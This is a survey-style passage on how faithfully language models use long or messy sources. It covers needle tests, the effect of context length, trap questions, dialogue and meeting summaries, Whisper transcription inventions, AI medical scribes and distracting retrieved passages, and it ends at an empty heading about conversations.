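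### Where the evidence sits

*Lost in the Middle* (2023) reported that models used information in a long prompt well when it was near the beginning or end, and less well when it was in the middle.

Some newer models no longer have this weakness. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, placed a paragraph of invented facts at ten different depths in the fiction of Honoré de Balzac. Models could not have learned these facts in training, so they had to find them in the text. Each quiz of 30 questions covered facts stated in the text, conclusions that followed from them, and things the text never mentioned. The tests used four inexpensive models from 2025, at ten lengths up to each model's maximum:

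| Model | Longest source (tokens) | Stated facts, all lengths | Stated facts, longest source | Inferences, longest source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,000,000 | 98.4% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 128,000 | 99.4% | 99.0% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 272,000 | 96.4% | 89.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 175,000 | 78.7% | 68.0% | 48.0% |

Gemini and DeepSeek reported the stated facts almost equally well wherever they appeared in the text. GPT-5 mini's score dropped to about 80% when the facts were exactly halfway through. Claude Haiku showed the old pattern, with its score on inferences falling to nearly 50% in the middle and recovering towards the end. Users can check a model for this by moving the same passage around in a typical long document. A user who already knows which passage matters can put it at the start or end as an easy precaution.

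Gemini's result at a million tokens (about 750,000 words) is impressive, but all the facts were in one paragraph. The result is also weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026, which are much stronger. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili made the shorter sources by summarising Balzac's text to the required length rather than taking extracts, so style and density changed along with length.

### How much text surrounds it

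To isolate the effect of length, an experiment has to keep the evidence easy to find. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) did this by inserting filler between the facts and the question in short maths, general knowledge and coding problems. They separately tested whether the models could recite the facts and the question word for word.

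Adding 30,000 tokens of essays as filler lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in answering general-knowledge problems by 24.2%, even though the model could still find the problems in the text. It recited 970 of 1,000 perfectly, as many as it did without the filler.

Essays might distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. One problem stated that x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 + 46. After 25,000 spaces, a model repeated these facts and worked out that x2 was 100, but then answered that x3 couldn't be determined because the value of x2 was missing. On a task of adding three numbers from a list of 50, Llama's accuracy fell by 48 points with 30,000 spaces. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points when the facts came after the spaces, next to the question.

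In the strictest version, the software prevented the model from attending to the filler. The model worked from the same words as in the short problem, but with a gap of 30,000 positions between the facts and the question. Llama's score still fell by 20 to 50 points, depending on the task, and Mistral-7B's by 8 to 34. Du and colleagues link this to a bias towards some positions over others that models acquire in training.

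Larger commercial models mostly held up better. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on maths and 1 on general knowledge, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6 on maths. Claude lost 68 points on general knowledge, which is so far out of line that it may reflect a failure to answer in the expected form. (The results for Claude also contain identical figures for two different tasks, so at least one row is probably wrong.)

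These tasks do not measure faithfulness directly, but answering from a document often requires simple reasoning, such as working out when a lease ends from its start date and duration. A mistake in that reasoning makes the answer contradict the source, even if the model found the right clause.

Du and colleagues propose a remedy in which the model copies out the relevant passages, then answers in a fresh prompt that contains only those passages and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy on maths from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on questions about collections of documents, and nothing on one set at 128,000 tokens. The method only works when the model can find the right passages, because anything it fails to copy is missing from the second prompt.

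### Questions the source cannot answer

In a standard needle-in-a-haystack test, the experimenter plants a sentence in a long text and asks about it. A high score shows that a model can locate a fact, but it is poor evidence of faithfulness for two reasons. Roig (2025) points out in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* that the planted sentence often stands out because it is unrelated to the text around it. The text also always contains the answer, so the test can't show whether the model would invent one if it were missing.

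Roig's benchmark, RIKER, includes questions that have no answer in the source. It is built from a database of invented people, companies, properties and dates. Templates turn the records into leases, sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations, varying the style and the order of sections. The same people appear consistently across documents, so a sales agent who closed a lease can also be the subject of an evaluation. Because the documents come from the database, the right answer to every question is already known, and a program can score replies without human annotators or an LLM judge.

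Some trap questions ask about a person or company that appears in none of the documents, so any specific answer is a fabrication. The names come from an unused part of the same pool, which makes them look plausible. Other trap questions ask for a detail that a particular document lacks, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. The fabrication rate is the share of trap questions that a model gets wrong.

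*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) applied this method to 35 open-weight models (models that anyone can download), processing 172 billion tokens in all. Each model answered the questions eight times at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing the next token, and at zero the model always picks the most probable one. These are the fabrication rates at each model's best setting. The last column is a recalculation for the 11 models that Roig tested at every length:

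| Source length (tokens) | Models tested | Lowest rate | Models below 10% | Median of the same 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 35 | 1.19% (GLM-4.5) | 7 | 23% |
| 128,000 | 26 | 3.19% (GLM-4.5) | 5 | 22% |
| 200,000 | 11 | 10.25% (Qwen3-Next) | 0 | 41% |

The lowest fabrication rate rises from 1.19% at 32,000 tokens to 10.25% at 200,000, but the two rates come from different models. Roig left out models that did not support a given length, and none of the five with the lowest rates at 32,000 tokens were tested at 200,000. This is part of the reason no rate at 200,000 tokens is below 10%. The last column is a fairer guide to the effect of length. For a typical model, the fabrication rate hardly changed between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, then nearly doubled by 200,000. All 11 models had a higher rate at 200,000 tokens than at 32,000, though for one of them the rise was less than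 one percentage point.

Individual models followed very different paths. The first study, from 2025, used the same kinds of documents and questions but only one temperature:

| Model | Study | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | First | 10.2% | 22.9% | 78.6% |
| | Larger | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | First | 28.4% | 47.1% | 48.9% |
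| | Larger | 28.08% | 38.82% | 43.29% |
| Qwen3-Next | First | 40.9% | 9.6% | 15.2% |
| | Larger | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |

GLM-4.6 officially supports 200,000 tokens, but at that length it fabricated answers to most of the trap questions. Its good results at 32,000 tokens did not predict this, so a company should test a model at the length the company plans to use.

Qwen3-Next seemed to improve with length in the first study. Roig attributes this, almost certainly correctly, to the small number of questions at 32,000 tokens. Only about 11 of the 110 questions were traps, so each counted for about nine percentage points, and running them eight times could not make them more representative. The apparent improvement disappeared in the larger study, which used many more questions and found a rate of 7.04% at the same length.

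RIKER also shows that a model's ability to find facts is a poor guide to how often it invents them. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of single-document questions correctly but fabricated answers to 50% of the trap questions. GLM-4.5 Air had similar accuracy, at 91%, but fabricated answers to only 3% of the trap questions. A test with planted sentences would not show this difference in fabrication.

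These rates call for some caution. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which sells AI software to businesses and so has a commercial interest in the subject, although the planned release of the data would let others check the results. The documents are artificial and much tidier than a real archive, with no scanning errors or contradictory records. Longer sources also contained more documents of the same kind, from 110 at 32,000 tokens to 637 at 200,000 in the first study, so a model had more similar names and figures to confuse as well as more text to read. Trap questions are deliberately hard. If only one in 50 of a company's real questions has no answer in its documents, a 40% fabrication rate on such questions adds less than one percentage point to the overall error rate.

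Changing the temperature does little to prevent fabrication. Roig found that raising it above zero lowered the fabrication rate in only 53% of the combinations of model, length and hardware. Temperature has more effect on another problem with long prompts, where the model repeats itself until it reaches the output limit. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B did this in 14% of replies at temperature zero and 2% at temperature 1. Roig suggests 0.4 or 0.7 as a compromise.

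### Refusals that count as faithful

Telling some models not to invent anything can make them overlook facts that are in a long source. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili ran every quiz with two prompts. In the standard prompt, they asked for the most logical answer that the text supported. In the stricter one, they also told the model to reply "Not mentioned in the text or story" when the information was missing, and ended with "Don't make it up."

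With the longest source, GPT-5 mini invented answers to 27% of the questions about missing information, and the stricter prompt reduced this to 10%. But the model's score on stated facts fell from 89% to 72%, and its score on inferences from 88% to 68%, because it had started to reply that facts were missing when they were in the text. When the facts were scattered through the source instead of kept together, some quizzes had scores of 0% on both stated facts and inferences and 100% for faithfulness, which is what a model would get by answering "not mentioned" to every question.

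Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call this "faithfulness masking". FaithEval's unanswerable questions have the same weakness. RIKER avoids it by also scoring questions that the source does answer.

The stricter prompt hurt some models much more than others. Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude Haiku lost less than one point on stated facts across all lengths, and DeepSeek also invented fewer answers. GPT-5 mini lost an average of six points, mostly on long sources with the facts in the middle or later. Before adding such an instruction, it makes sense to test it on questions whose answers are deep in a long document.

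### How many places must be combined

Many questions about long documents need facts from several places. RIKER includes questions such as how many leases a landlord has, or what the total monthly rent is. In the first study, Qwen3-Next's accuracy on these questions fell from 92.6% at 32,000 tokens to 80.8% at 128,000 and 59.6% at 200,000. On questions that needed only one document, it scored 91.4%, 94.0% and 88.8% at the same lengths. Both kinds of question came with the same text, so the amount of text alone can't explain the drop.

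The number of documents to combine also grew, from 10 leases in the shortest collection to 60 in the longest. If a model had a 97% chance of reading each lease correctly, and its errors were independent, it would have a 74% chance (0.97¹⁰) of getting the total rent right for 10 leases and a 16% chance (0.97⁶⁰) for 60.

Roig does not count these errors as hallucinations, because they can come from a missed document or bad arithmetic. The distinction hardly matters to the user, since a wrong total contradicts the source whatever caused it. Roig suggests breaking the question into separate lookups, one document at a time. Ordinary software can then add the results.

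Ebrahimzadeh and Salili distributed ten facts through each model's longest source in nine patterns. With the standard prompt, DeepSeek reported 90% to 100% of the stated facts, about the same as when the facts were together in a single paragraph. Gemini reported 70% to 90%, down from 99%, and Claude Haiku reported 0% to 60%, down from 68%. Haiku reported only 40% even when most of the facts were near the beginning and end, where position should help, which suggests that scattering itself makes the model miss facts.

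GPT-5 mini's results are harder to explain that way. It reported all ten facts when they were evenly spread, and none in one pattern that clustered them around the middle. This looks more like an effect of position than a failure to cope with dispersed evidence, which is how Ebrahimzadeh and Salili present it. They also calculate that a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 100,000, but they treat the ten answers in a quiz as independent. All ten came from one reply, so a single decision to answer "not mentioned" throughout could produce all ten failures.

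Regulations are a practical case, because a small slip in one clause can change what the law requires. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization*, built a benchmark called DetailBench from Chinese, American and European regulations, along with some synthetic documents. A model has to extract each requirement and decide whether a facility complies. The benchmark covers five kinds of error:

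| Detail | The regulation | The model's version |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | At most 70 MPa | At most 75 MPa |
| Unit | 70 MPa | 70 bar |
| Scope | Stationary storage | All storage systems |
| Obligation | Operators "shall" hold a certificate | Operators "should" hold one |
| Condition | Applies above 50 MPa | Condition left out |

In one case, a question was about a hydrogen store operating at 75 MPa. The standard set the legal limit at 70 MPa, but the model reported it as 75 MPa, apparently copying the number from the question. A reader would have wrongly concluded that the store was legal.

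Qwen2.5-7B got 22% of details wrong with sources of 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, 29% with 16,000 to 32,000, and 36% with 32,000 to 64,000. But the longer sources also contained more documents, from at most three in the shortest to between 8 and 15 in the longest. The longest sources exceeded the model's 32,000-token context window, so the 36% may partly reflect text that it could not process properly.

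Liu and colleagues report that as sources got longer, the share of correct details fell from 78% to 64% and the share of correct compliance decisions fell from 71% to 58%, a relative drop of about 18% in each case. These figures give little support to their conclusion that length harms details more than overall judgement.

Their remedy is a form of the preference training that Context-DPO uses. Each training pair contains two answers that are identical except for one detail, such as "70 MPa" and "75 MPa", so the model learns from that detail rather than from differences in style. Across all lengths, this reduced Qwen2.5-7B's error rate from 28% to 11%. Ordinary preference training reduced it to 15%, and fetching relevant passages first, with no extra training, reduced it to 23%. With their method, the error rate still rose from 8% on the shortest sources to 15% on the longest.

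### How long the answer is

Long answers have more opportunities for error because they contain more claims, and in some models the later claims are also less faithful than the earlier ones. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested four small models on summarising documents of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The long summaries could be up to 30% as long as the source. An entailment model scored each claim from 0 to 1 against its best-matching source sentence, much as SummaC does. The study then divided each summary into five equal parts and averaged the scores in each.

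For Llama-3.1-8B's summaries of 8,000-token Wikipedia articles, the average faithfulness scores of the five parts, in order, were 0.76, 0.70, 0.72, 0.69 and 0.61. The last part was 0.11 below the average of the other four. Faithfulness declined similarly in Llama's summaries of scientific papers and government reports, but the last part of Mistral-7B's summaries was often about as faithful as the rest. In summaries of 100 to 200 words, the decline was about the same for sources of 1,000 and 8,000 tokens, so it seems to depend more on the length of the answer than on the length of the source.

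One possible explanation is that summaries naturally end with less important or more general material. Yang and colleagues checked this against journalists' summaries, whose scores dipped in the middle but recovered at the end. The check is only partly convincing, because the journalists' summaries were short news highlights, whereas models tend to end with a general conclusion. A faithful conclusion of this kind can still score badly, because the scoring method never combines source sentences.

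The other explanation is that the model increasingly attends to what it has already written. As its summary grew, Llama's attention shifted from the source to its own text, while Mistral's changed little. Llama's shift fits the Lookback Lens finding that text tends to be unfaithful when attention to the source is low. This evidence is correlational, and a longer summary gives the model more of its own text to attend to anyway.

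Yang and colleagues compared several remedies on 7,000-token articles. Two of them had the same average score for the whole summary but very different endings:

| Method | Average of first four parts | Last part |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B alone | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| AdaCAD | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Summarise in chunks, then merge | 0.77 | 0.75 |

AdaCAD, which subtracts the influence of parametric knowledge, improved everything except the ending. Summarising the source in chunks and merging the results nearly removed the decline, probably because the model handles only a short stretch of text while writing each partial summary. Asking for a long report one section at a time is a simple way to get a similar benefit.

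Researchers developed chunking and merging for books, which were too long for most models to read at once. In 2024, Kim, Chang and colleagues, in *FABLES*, used it to test five models on 26 novels and other narrative books with an average length of 121,000 tokens. Paying people to read that much would have been expensive, so the researchers hired 14 people who had already read the books for pleasure. All the books were from 2023 or 2024, which made it less likely that the models had seen them in training. The readers judged 3,158 claims from 130 summaries:

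| Model | Chunk size (tokens) | Faithful | Unfaithful | Partly supported or unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9% | 2.1% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2% | 4.6% | 17.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6% | 7.6% | 14.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5% | 11.3% | 17.2% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7% | 11.5% | 19.9% |

All five models are now obsolete. Even the best model's typical summary of 23 claims included about two that the book did not fully support. GPT-4 with small chunks did as well as GPT-4 Turbo with chunks nearly 50 times larger, but the models differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of chunk size.

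About 39% of the unfaithful claims the researchers analysed concerned the state of a character or relationship, and 32% concerned events. Few were as simple as a wrong name or date. One summary said that a character's father was pressing him to join the family business, but in the book the father bribes people to help his son get the job he wants. Refuting half of the unfaithful claims required reasoning from the story, because no single sentence contradicted them. Readers also complained that the summaries left out important details, and even Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo gave too much space to the ends of books and too little to the beginnings.

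Kim and colleagues tried to automate the checking on seven of the shorter books. Their best method gave Claude 3 Opus the entire book and one claim at a time, but its F1 for unfaithful claims was only 58%. Fetching a few relevant passages for each claim worked less well, since the evidence about a character or a theme may be spread over the whole story. One reader said that 20 or 30 different quotations could have supported one very general claim.

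## What changes when the source is informal, mis-transcribed or cluttered?

Informal conversation leaves a lot unsaid, so a model summarising it has to guess more. A transcript may also differ from what people said, so a summary can be faithful to the transcript and still misreport the conversation. Search results can be cluttered with passages that look relevant but don't contain the answer.

### What people leave unsaid

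Suppose three housemates are messaging about their boiler. Nadia writes that it has died again. Owen replies that he'll ring Marek after lunch and adds that the last repair was "a bargain at £400", since it lasted a week. Carla suggests a visit on Thursday, then writes "sorry, Friday". Here are three wrong summaries:

| Summary | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| "Carla will ring Marek." | Wrong speaker: Owen offered to ring |
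| "Owen rang Marek after lunch." | A plan reported as done |
| "Owen will ring Marek, their plumber." | A plausible inference stated as fact: Marek could be the landlord |

A summary would be wrong if it gave the day as Thursday, which Carla corrected, or described Owen as pleased with the price, since he was being ironic.

The housemates don't explain who Marek is because they all know. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that cooperative speakers say as much as the listener needs and no more. A journalist writes for strangers and has to explain who everyone is, so a news article has fewer of these gaps.

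Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024), in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, called guesses like "their plumber" circumstantial inferences. They had GPT-4 and a small open model, Alpaca-13B, summarise short dialogues from two datasets. One dataset contains chats that linguists invented, and the other contains everyday spoken conversations. Two linguists marked any words in the summaries that distorted the dialogue or lacked evidence in it. One of the researchers then sorted the errors by type.

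About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained an error. Circumstantial inferences made up roughly 38% of the two models' errors, but only 1% of the errors made by BART, an older and smaller summariser. In one dialogue, Cameron calls Peyton "honey" and apologises for not having time to come home. The summary describes Peyton as Cameron's daughter, which is possible, but people also call their partners "honey".

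The newer models also made more mistakes about who said what. Of their reference errors, 58% credited something to the wrong person, compared with 5% of BART's. Most of BART's reference errors were misinterpreted pronouns.

Measured error rates depend heavily on whether inferences count as errors. Ignoring circumstantial inferences would lower GPT-4's error rate from 23% to about 14%, assuming that each faulty summary had one error and that GPT-4 made the same mix of errors as the two models combined. Ferracane and colleagues think such inferences may be reasonable in casual chat but not everywhere. Inferring that two people are related is usually harmless, but inferring diabetes from a conversation about blood sugar could affect a patient's treatment.

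They contrast their 23% with an earlier study in which GPT-3 made errors in fewer than 5% of its news summaries. The gap is weak evidence that informality causes errors, because the two studies also used different models, texts and annotators. Few benchmarks vary informality while keeping the content fixed. A proper test would give a model the same facts once as a report and once as a chat, with the same request for a summary. Du and colleagues isolated the effect of length in a similar way, by adding blank space.

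### Meetings and interviews

Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024), in *TofuEval*, used longer conversations: 50 broadcast interviews and 50 extracts from city council meetings, each of 800 to 1,200 words. Five models summarised each one three times, focusing on a different topic each time. Professional linguists judged every sentence and explained each error they found. A summary failed if any of its sentences did. These are the shares of summaries that failed:

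| | Interviews, main topic | Interviews, minor topic | Meetings, main topic | Meetings, minor topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.2% | 27.2% | 10.9% | 19.8% |
| Average of five models | 37.2% | 46.0% | 30.4% | 43.6% |

The models, now obsolete, did worse on topics that the speakers had barely discussed. With little to summarise, the four open models tended to add information from outside the conversation. GPT-3.5 Turbo more often gave off-topic summaries, and occasionally replied that nobody had discussed the topic. Asking what a meeting decided about parking, when parking came up only once, is therefore riskier than asking for the main decisions.

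Many of the errors come from the way people talk. In one interview, a guest argued that airlines had forfeited the right to regulate themselves, and the summary stated this as fact. In another example, a judge's ruling could allow thousands of students to graduate, but the summary stated that the judge had already allowed it.

These errors were hard to detect automatically. When GPT-4 judged single sentences, its balanced accuracy was only 65% to 68% on main topics but 80% to 90% on minor ones, where more of the errors consisted of outside information. On the shorter dialogues, the best method that Ferracane and colleagues tried reached 70%, and SummaC did no better than chance.

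### New rules for counting inferences

Some later work has relaxed the definition of an error. *Don't Scroll Back* (2026), a study of summarising conversations as they happen, instructs its judge to accept any "reasonable inference" that follows naturally from the transcript. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) describes a checklist for judging conversation summaries. Its developers loosened the faithfulness checks because human annotators had accepted plausible interpretations, such as a closing remark interpreting a set of ratings. The checklist also allows a summary to report only one view when a speaker wavers between two.

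These rules suit readers who want the gist. But "Marek, their plumber" might pass under them and would fail under the 2024 rules, so a lower error rate in a newer study doesn't necessarily mean that models have improved. The looser rule on speakers who waver is also risky for meeting minutes, because people usually need the final position.

*DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a framework for errors in summaries of conversations between a person and an AI assistant, uses finer categories. It counts swapped speakers and turns in the wrong order as hallucinations, and missed turns as incompleteness.

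Workplace jargon causes a related problem. In an example from *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025), a model had to explain what "ladder climbing" meant in a meeting. The participants were using the phrase for something specific to their evaluation of a speech-to-text system, but the model gave a general explanation of how people improve models, evidently relying on its parametric knowledge of the phrase.

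### Turning a document into a conversation

Tools such as Google's NotebookLM turn a formal document into an informal podcast discussion between two hosts. Dutta, Dhamecha and Shivaswamy (2026), in *On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents*, describe a podcast that NotebookLM made from *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind most language models. The hosts mention ChatGPT as part of the paper's legacy. This is true, but the source doesn't support it because the paper was written before ChatGPT existed.

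Dutta and colleagues had five models write podcast scripts from about 1,500 academic, legal, policy, financial and medical documents, each 2 to 50 pages long. GPT-4o then scored every turn from 1 (entirely unfaithful) to 5 (faithful). GPT-4o's scripts did best, averaging 3.89, and a second judge, Qwen2.5-72B, also rated them above its own scripts. Scripts from academic papers had the lowest average (3.38) and those from policy documents the highest (4.05).

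These averages don't show how often a model hallucinates, because a score of 3.89 could come from many slightly unfaithful turns or a few wholly invented ones. They also include the host's questions and small talk, which may make no claims about the document. Ten people scored 328 of the turns, and their scores had a correlation of 0.63 with GPT-4o's, so GPT-4o is useful for comparing models but not dependable on a single turn. All five models are well behind current ones.

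In the study's remedy, a small detector checks each new turn against the document as the dialogue is generated. If it flags a turn, the model rewrites that turn using only facts in the document. Correcting the turn immediately keeps the other speaker from building on the error. On 20 documents of unfamiliar kinds, this raised GPT-4o's average score from 4.0 to 4.4. The detector's F1 for unfaithful turns was only 67%, so it missed some errors and flagged some faithful turns.

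### When the transcript is wrong

AI scribes, which many doctors now use to write their notes, transcribe the consultation with a speech recogniser and then turn the transcript into a note with a language model. Suppose the doctor says "fifteen milligrams" and the recogniser writes "fifty". A note that gives the dose as 50 mg is faithful to the transcript but dangerously wrong about the conversation, and a detector that compares the note with the transcript will pass it. If the model instead corrects the dose to 15 mg because 50 mg is unlikely, the same detector will flag a contradiction.

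Models sometimes repair errors in a transcript. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025), a review of systems for transcribing meetings, notes that a summary can compensate for some errors in the words and speaker labels. This helps when the context makes a garbled word obvious, but is much less likely to help with a number or a drug name, where the wrong version may look just as plausible.

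The usual measure of a recogniser's accuracy is the word error rate:

word error rate = (substituted words + inserted words + deleted words) / words spoken

Writing "fifty" for "fifteen" in a consultation of 1,000 words adds 0.1 percentage points to the word error rate, the same as writing "a" for "the". An average rate can also hide differences between speakers. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, tested six commercial services on speech from people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Even the most accurate service had a word error rate of 12% for them, compared with 6% for other speakers. The transcripts date from October 2023.

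### Words that nobody said

Some speech recognisers also invent whole sentences. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short recordings of people with and without aphasia through OpenAI's Whisper twice in spring 2023. Invented text tended to change between runs while genuine speech came out much the same, so they compared the two runs and checked the suspicious cases by hand. Whisper invented text for 187 recordings (1.4%). In one, the speaker said that someone had to call the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, and Whisper added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller".

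The researchers judged 38% of Whisper's inventions harmful because they described violence, made up facts about people, or imitated an authority such as a broadcaster or website. The true rate of invention was probably higher than the measured 1.4%, since the method misses any invention that appeared in both transcriptions of a recording. Whisper invented text more often for speakers with aphasia (1.7% against 1.2%), whose recordings contained longer pauses.

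Whisper's design explains the link with pauses. Its decoder is a language model guided by the audio, and it can continue with whatever text is probable when the audio contains little speech. A language model makes a similar error when it answers from parametric knowledge because a document lacks the answer. Medical consultations also have long silences while the doctor examines the patient or types.

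By December 2023, OpenAI had updated Whisper, and it invented text for only 12 of the 187 recordings. Koenecke and colleagues found no similar inventions when they ran the same recordings through services from five rival companies, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. The comparison favoured the rivals, because it used recordings on which Whisper was already known to fail.

*Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that three newer recognisers, Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and Funasr-ASR, also wrote text for 25% to 29% of recordings that contained only noise. Whisper itself is still widely used, with about 4.6 million downloads a month for its large-v3 version. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, found that this version wrote words for 62% of silent clips, 97% of music clips and 90% of clips of other sounds.

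In other tests of large-v3 on audio without speech, the rate was 40% in earlier work cited by *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), and 87% in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026). The rate clearly depends on the audio, and it should be far lower on ordinary speech. Zolkepli searched existing collections and found inventions and runaway repetition in 2.9% of clips from meetings recorded with distant microphones, but in only 0.05% of clips from parliamentary speeches.

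Several methods reduce the text that Whisper invents when no one is speaking, but they can also make it miss real speech. One version, trained with a lot of audio without speech, wrote words for 17% of silent clips, but it recovered only 41% of short spoken phrases, compared with 70% for large-v3, because it had learned to write less in general. Zolkepli added recordings of people saying the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching". The best resulting model wrote words for 2.4% of silent clips and recovered 83% of the spoken phrases, though it still wrote words for 48% of real recordings without a voice. Aparin and colleagues instead adjusted Whisper's internal activity as it ran, which cut the rate of invented text from 87% to 27% with a small loss of accuracy on speech.

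### From transcript to medical note

Asgari and colleagues found that 1.47% of sentences were unsupported in clinical notes from mock primary care consultations. Two doctors checked each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Of the unsupported sentences, 43% were fabrications and 30% were errors involving negation. Serious unsupported sentences were most common in the plan, the part of the note that sets out tests, drugs and follow-up.

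On average, each note had 0.4 unsupported sentences and 3.8 omissions. In earlier research, notes written by people averaged four omissions and at least one error, so the model compares well. But the doctors checked the notes against transcripts, so a note that repeated a speech recogniser's mistake would have counted as faithful. The researchers were also testing a system built by their own company, Tortus AI.

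The 1.47% is an average over 18 versions of the system, which differed greatly. Each version wrote notes for 25 consultations. One had 4 serious hallucinations and 24 serious omissions. A revised prompt that required every important negative finding, and "unknown" where information was missing, reduced these to 1 and 10. Another version first broke the transcript into a list of short facts and wrote the note from the list. It had 25 serious hallucinations and 47 serious omissions. A bare list may lose the surrounding talk that shows who said something or whether they took it back. When using the two-step method that Du and colleagues recommend for long sources, it is therefore probably safer to copy whole passages than isolated facts.

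*One note in three* (2026) is the most detailed recent test of commercial scribes. Sebastian Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three products and found errors in about a third of the notes. They recorded 618 findings, though one mistake can produce several findings. Clinicians checked samples without knowing how the errors had been classified or where they came from.

SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a test consultation in which the clinician suggests a rigid thumb splint and then decides on a wrist brace instead. One scribe's note recorded the splint as applied, which put a treatment that never happened into a medical record. The note combines two of the housemates' errors, keeping a withdrawn statement and reporting a plan as done.

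The results of one note in three and 1.47% of sentences may not be far apart, because a low rate per sentence can still affect many notes. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Such a range reflects differences in counting and in the task as well as between systems.

Evidence from real clinics is weaker because it often comes from doctors assessing their own notes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians produced 7,545 notes with a scribe and rated 356 of them for errors and possible harm. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* also relied on clinicians auditing their own notes. They considered the scribe safe as long as someone reads each note before filing it. A doctor at the end of a long clinic may not notice a missing symptom,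 so self-audit probably finds fewer errors than an independent check against the recording.

Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found that AI scribes had put wrong drug names and diagnoses in patients' records, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*. Twenty-seven scribes were in use, none of them regulated as a medical device. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*, Xi (2026) describes a trial comparing two scribes with ordinary note-taking. It found some improvement in measures of doctors' burnout, but also clinically significant inaccuracies.

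Giving the scribe a second source of evidence is one possible remedy. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that used video as well as sound, so that it could read medicine packets during simulated interviews about patients' medicines. It got 46 of 2,160 details wrong (2%), and only 10 of those were omissions. But the errors included several wrong drug names, and one record listed a prawn allergy as "nil known".

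### Passages that almost answer the question

In retrieval-augmented generation, the clutter comes from the search step. Suppose an employee asks what staff parking costs in 2026, and the search returns last year's parking notice, which gives £30 a month, and a page about canteen opening hours. The canteen page contains nothing that could pass for an answer. The parking notice is on the right subject, contains most of the words in the question and gives a monthly price, so the model can easily copy the £30 even though it is for the wrong year.

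*The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu et al., 2024) found that near misses, passages that ranked highly in the search but lacked the answer, made models less accurate, while adding random passages sometimes improved accuracy, by up to 35%. The gain from random text is harder to explain than the harm from near misses, and it comes from small models from 2023, so it doesn't justify padding prompts with it. In practice, a better search engine filters out the random passages first and leaves the harmful near misses.

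*The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz et al., 2025) measures how distracting an irrelevant passage is by the probability that a model answers from it instead of abstaining. Models trained on the most distracting passages were up to 7.5% more accurate than models trained on ordinary search results.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren et al., 2024) takes a related approach, checking whether the passages contain enough information for a definite answer. Large models answered well when the passages were sufficient, but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when they weren't. Google's small Gemma model answered 10% of questions wrongly with no passages and 66% wrongly with insufficient ones, apparently because having some relevant text made it much more willing to answer.

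Newer models still have this weakness to some degree, as PFaithBench showed with passages that lacked only the key fact. A system can reduce the risk by checking whether the passages are sufficient before it answers, and by showing the model each passage's date and title. When passages contradict each other, a case FaithEval tests, the answer should report both versions.

Apple ran into several of these problems with a feature that condensed a phone's notifications into a line or two. News alerts are already short and leave out background that readers are expected to know, and the feature could merge several unrelated alerts. In December 2024 it displayed, under the BBC's name, a false claim that a murder suspect had shot himself. A few weeks later it displayed a claim that the darts player Luke Littler had won the world championship, when he had only reached the final. Apple suspended the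 summaries for news and entertainment apps in January 2025.

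## What changes when the source is spread over a conversation?

In a conversation, the source text consists of the user's messages, any documents they supplied and the model's own replies so far. The software normally sends this whole history to the model with every new message, and the model has to work out which parts still hold. Models do much worse when a request is split across several messages. The strongest models handle a clearly marked correction well, but they still have trouble with a change of task or a passing remark from dozens of turns earlier.

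### One wrong date, several possible causes

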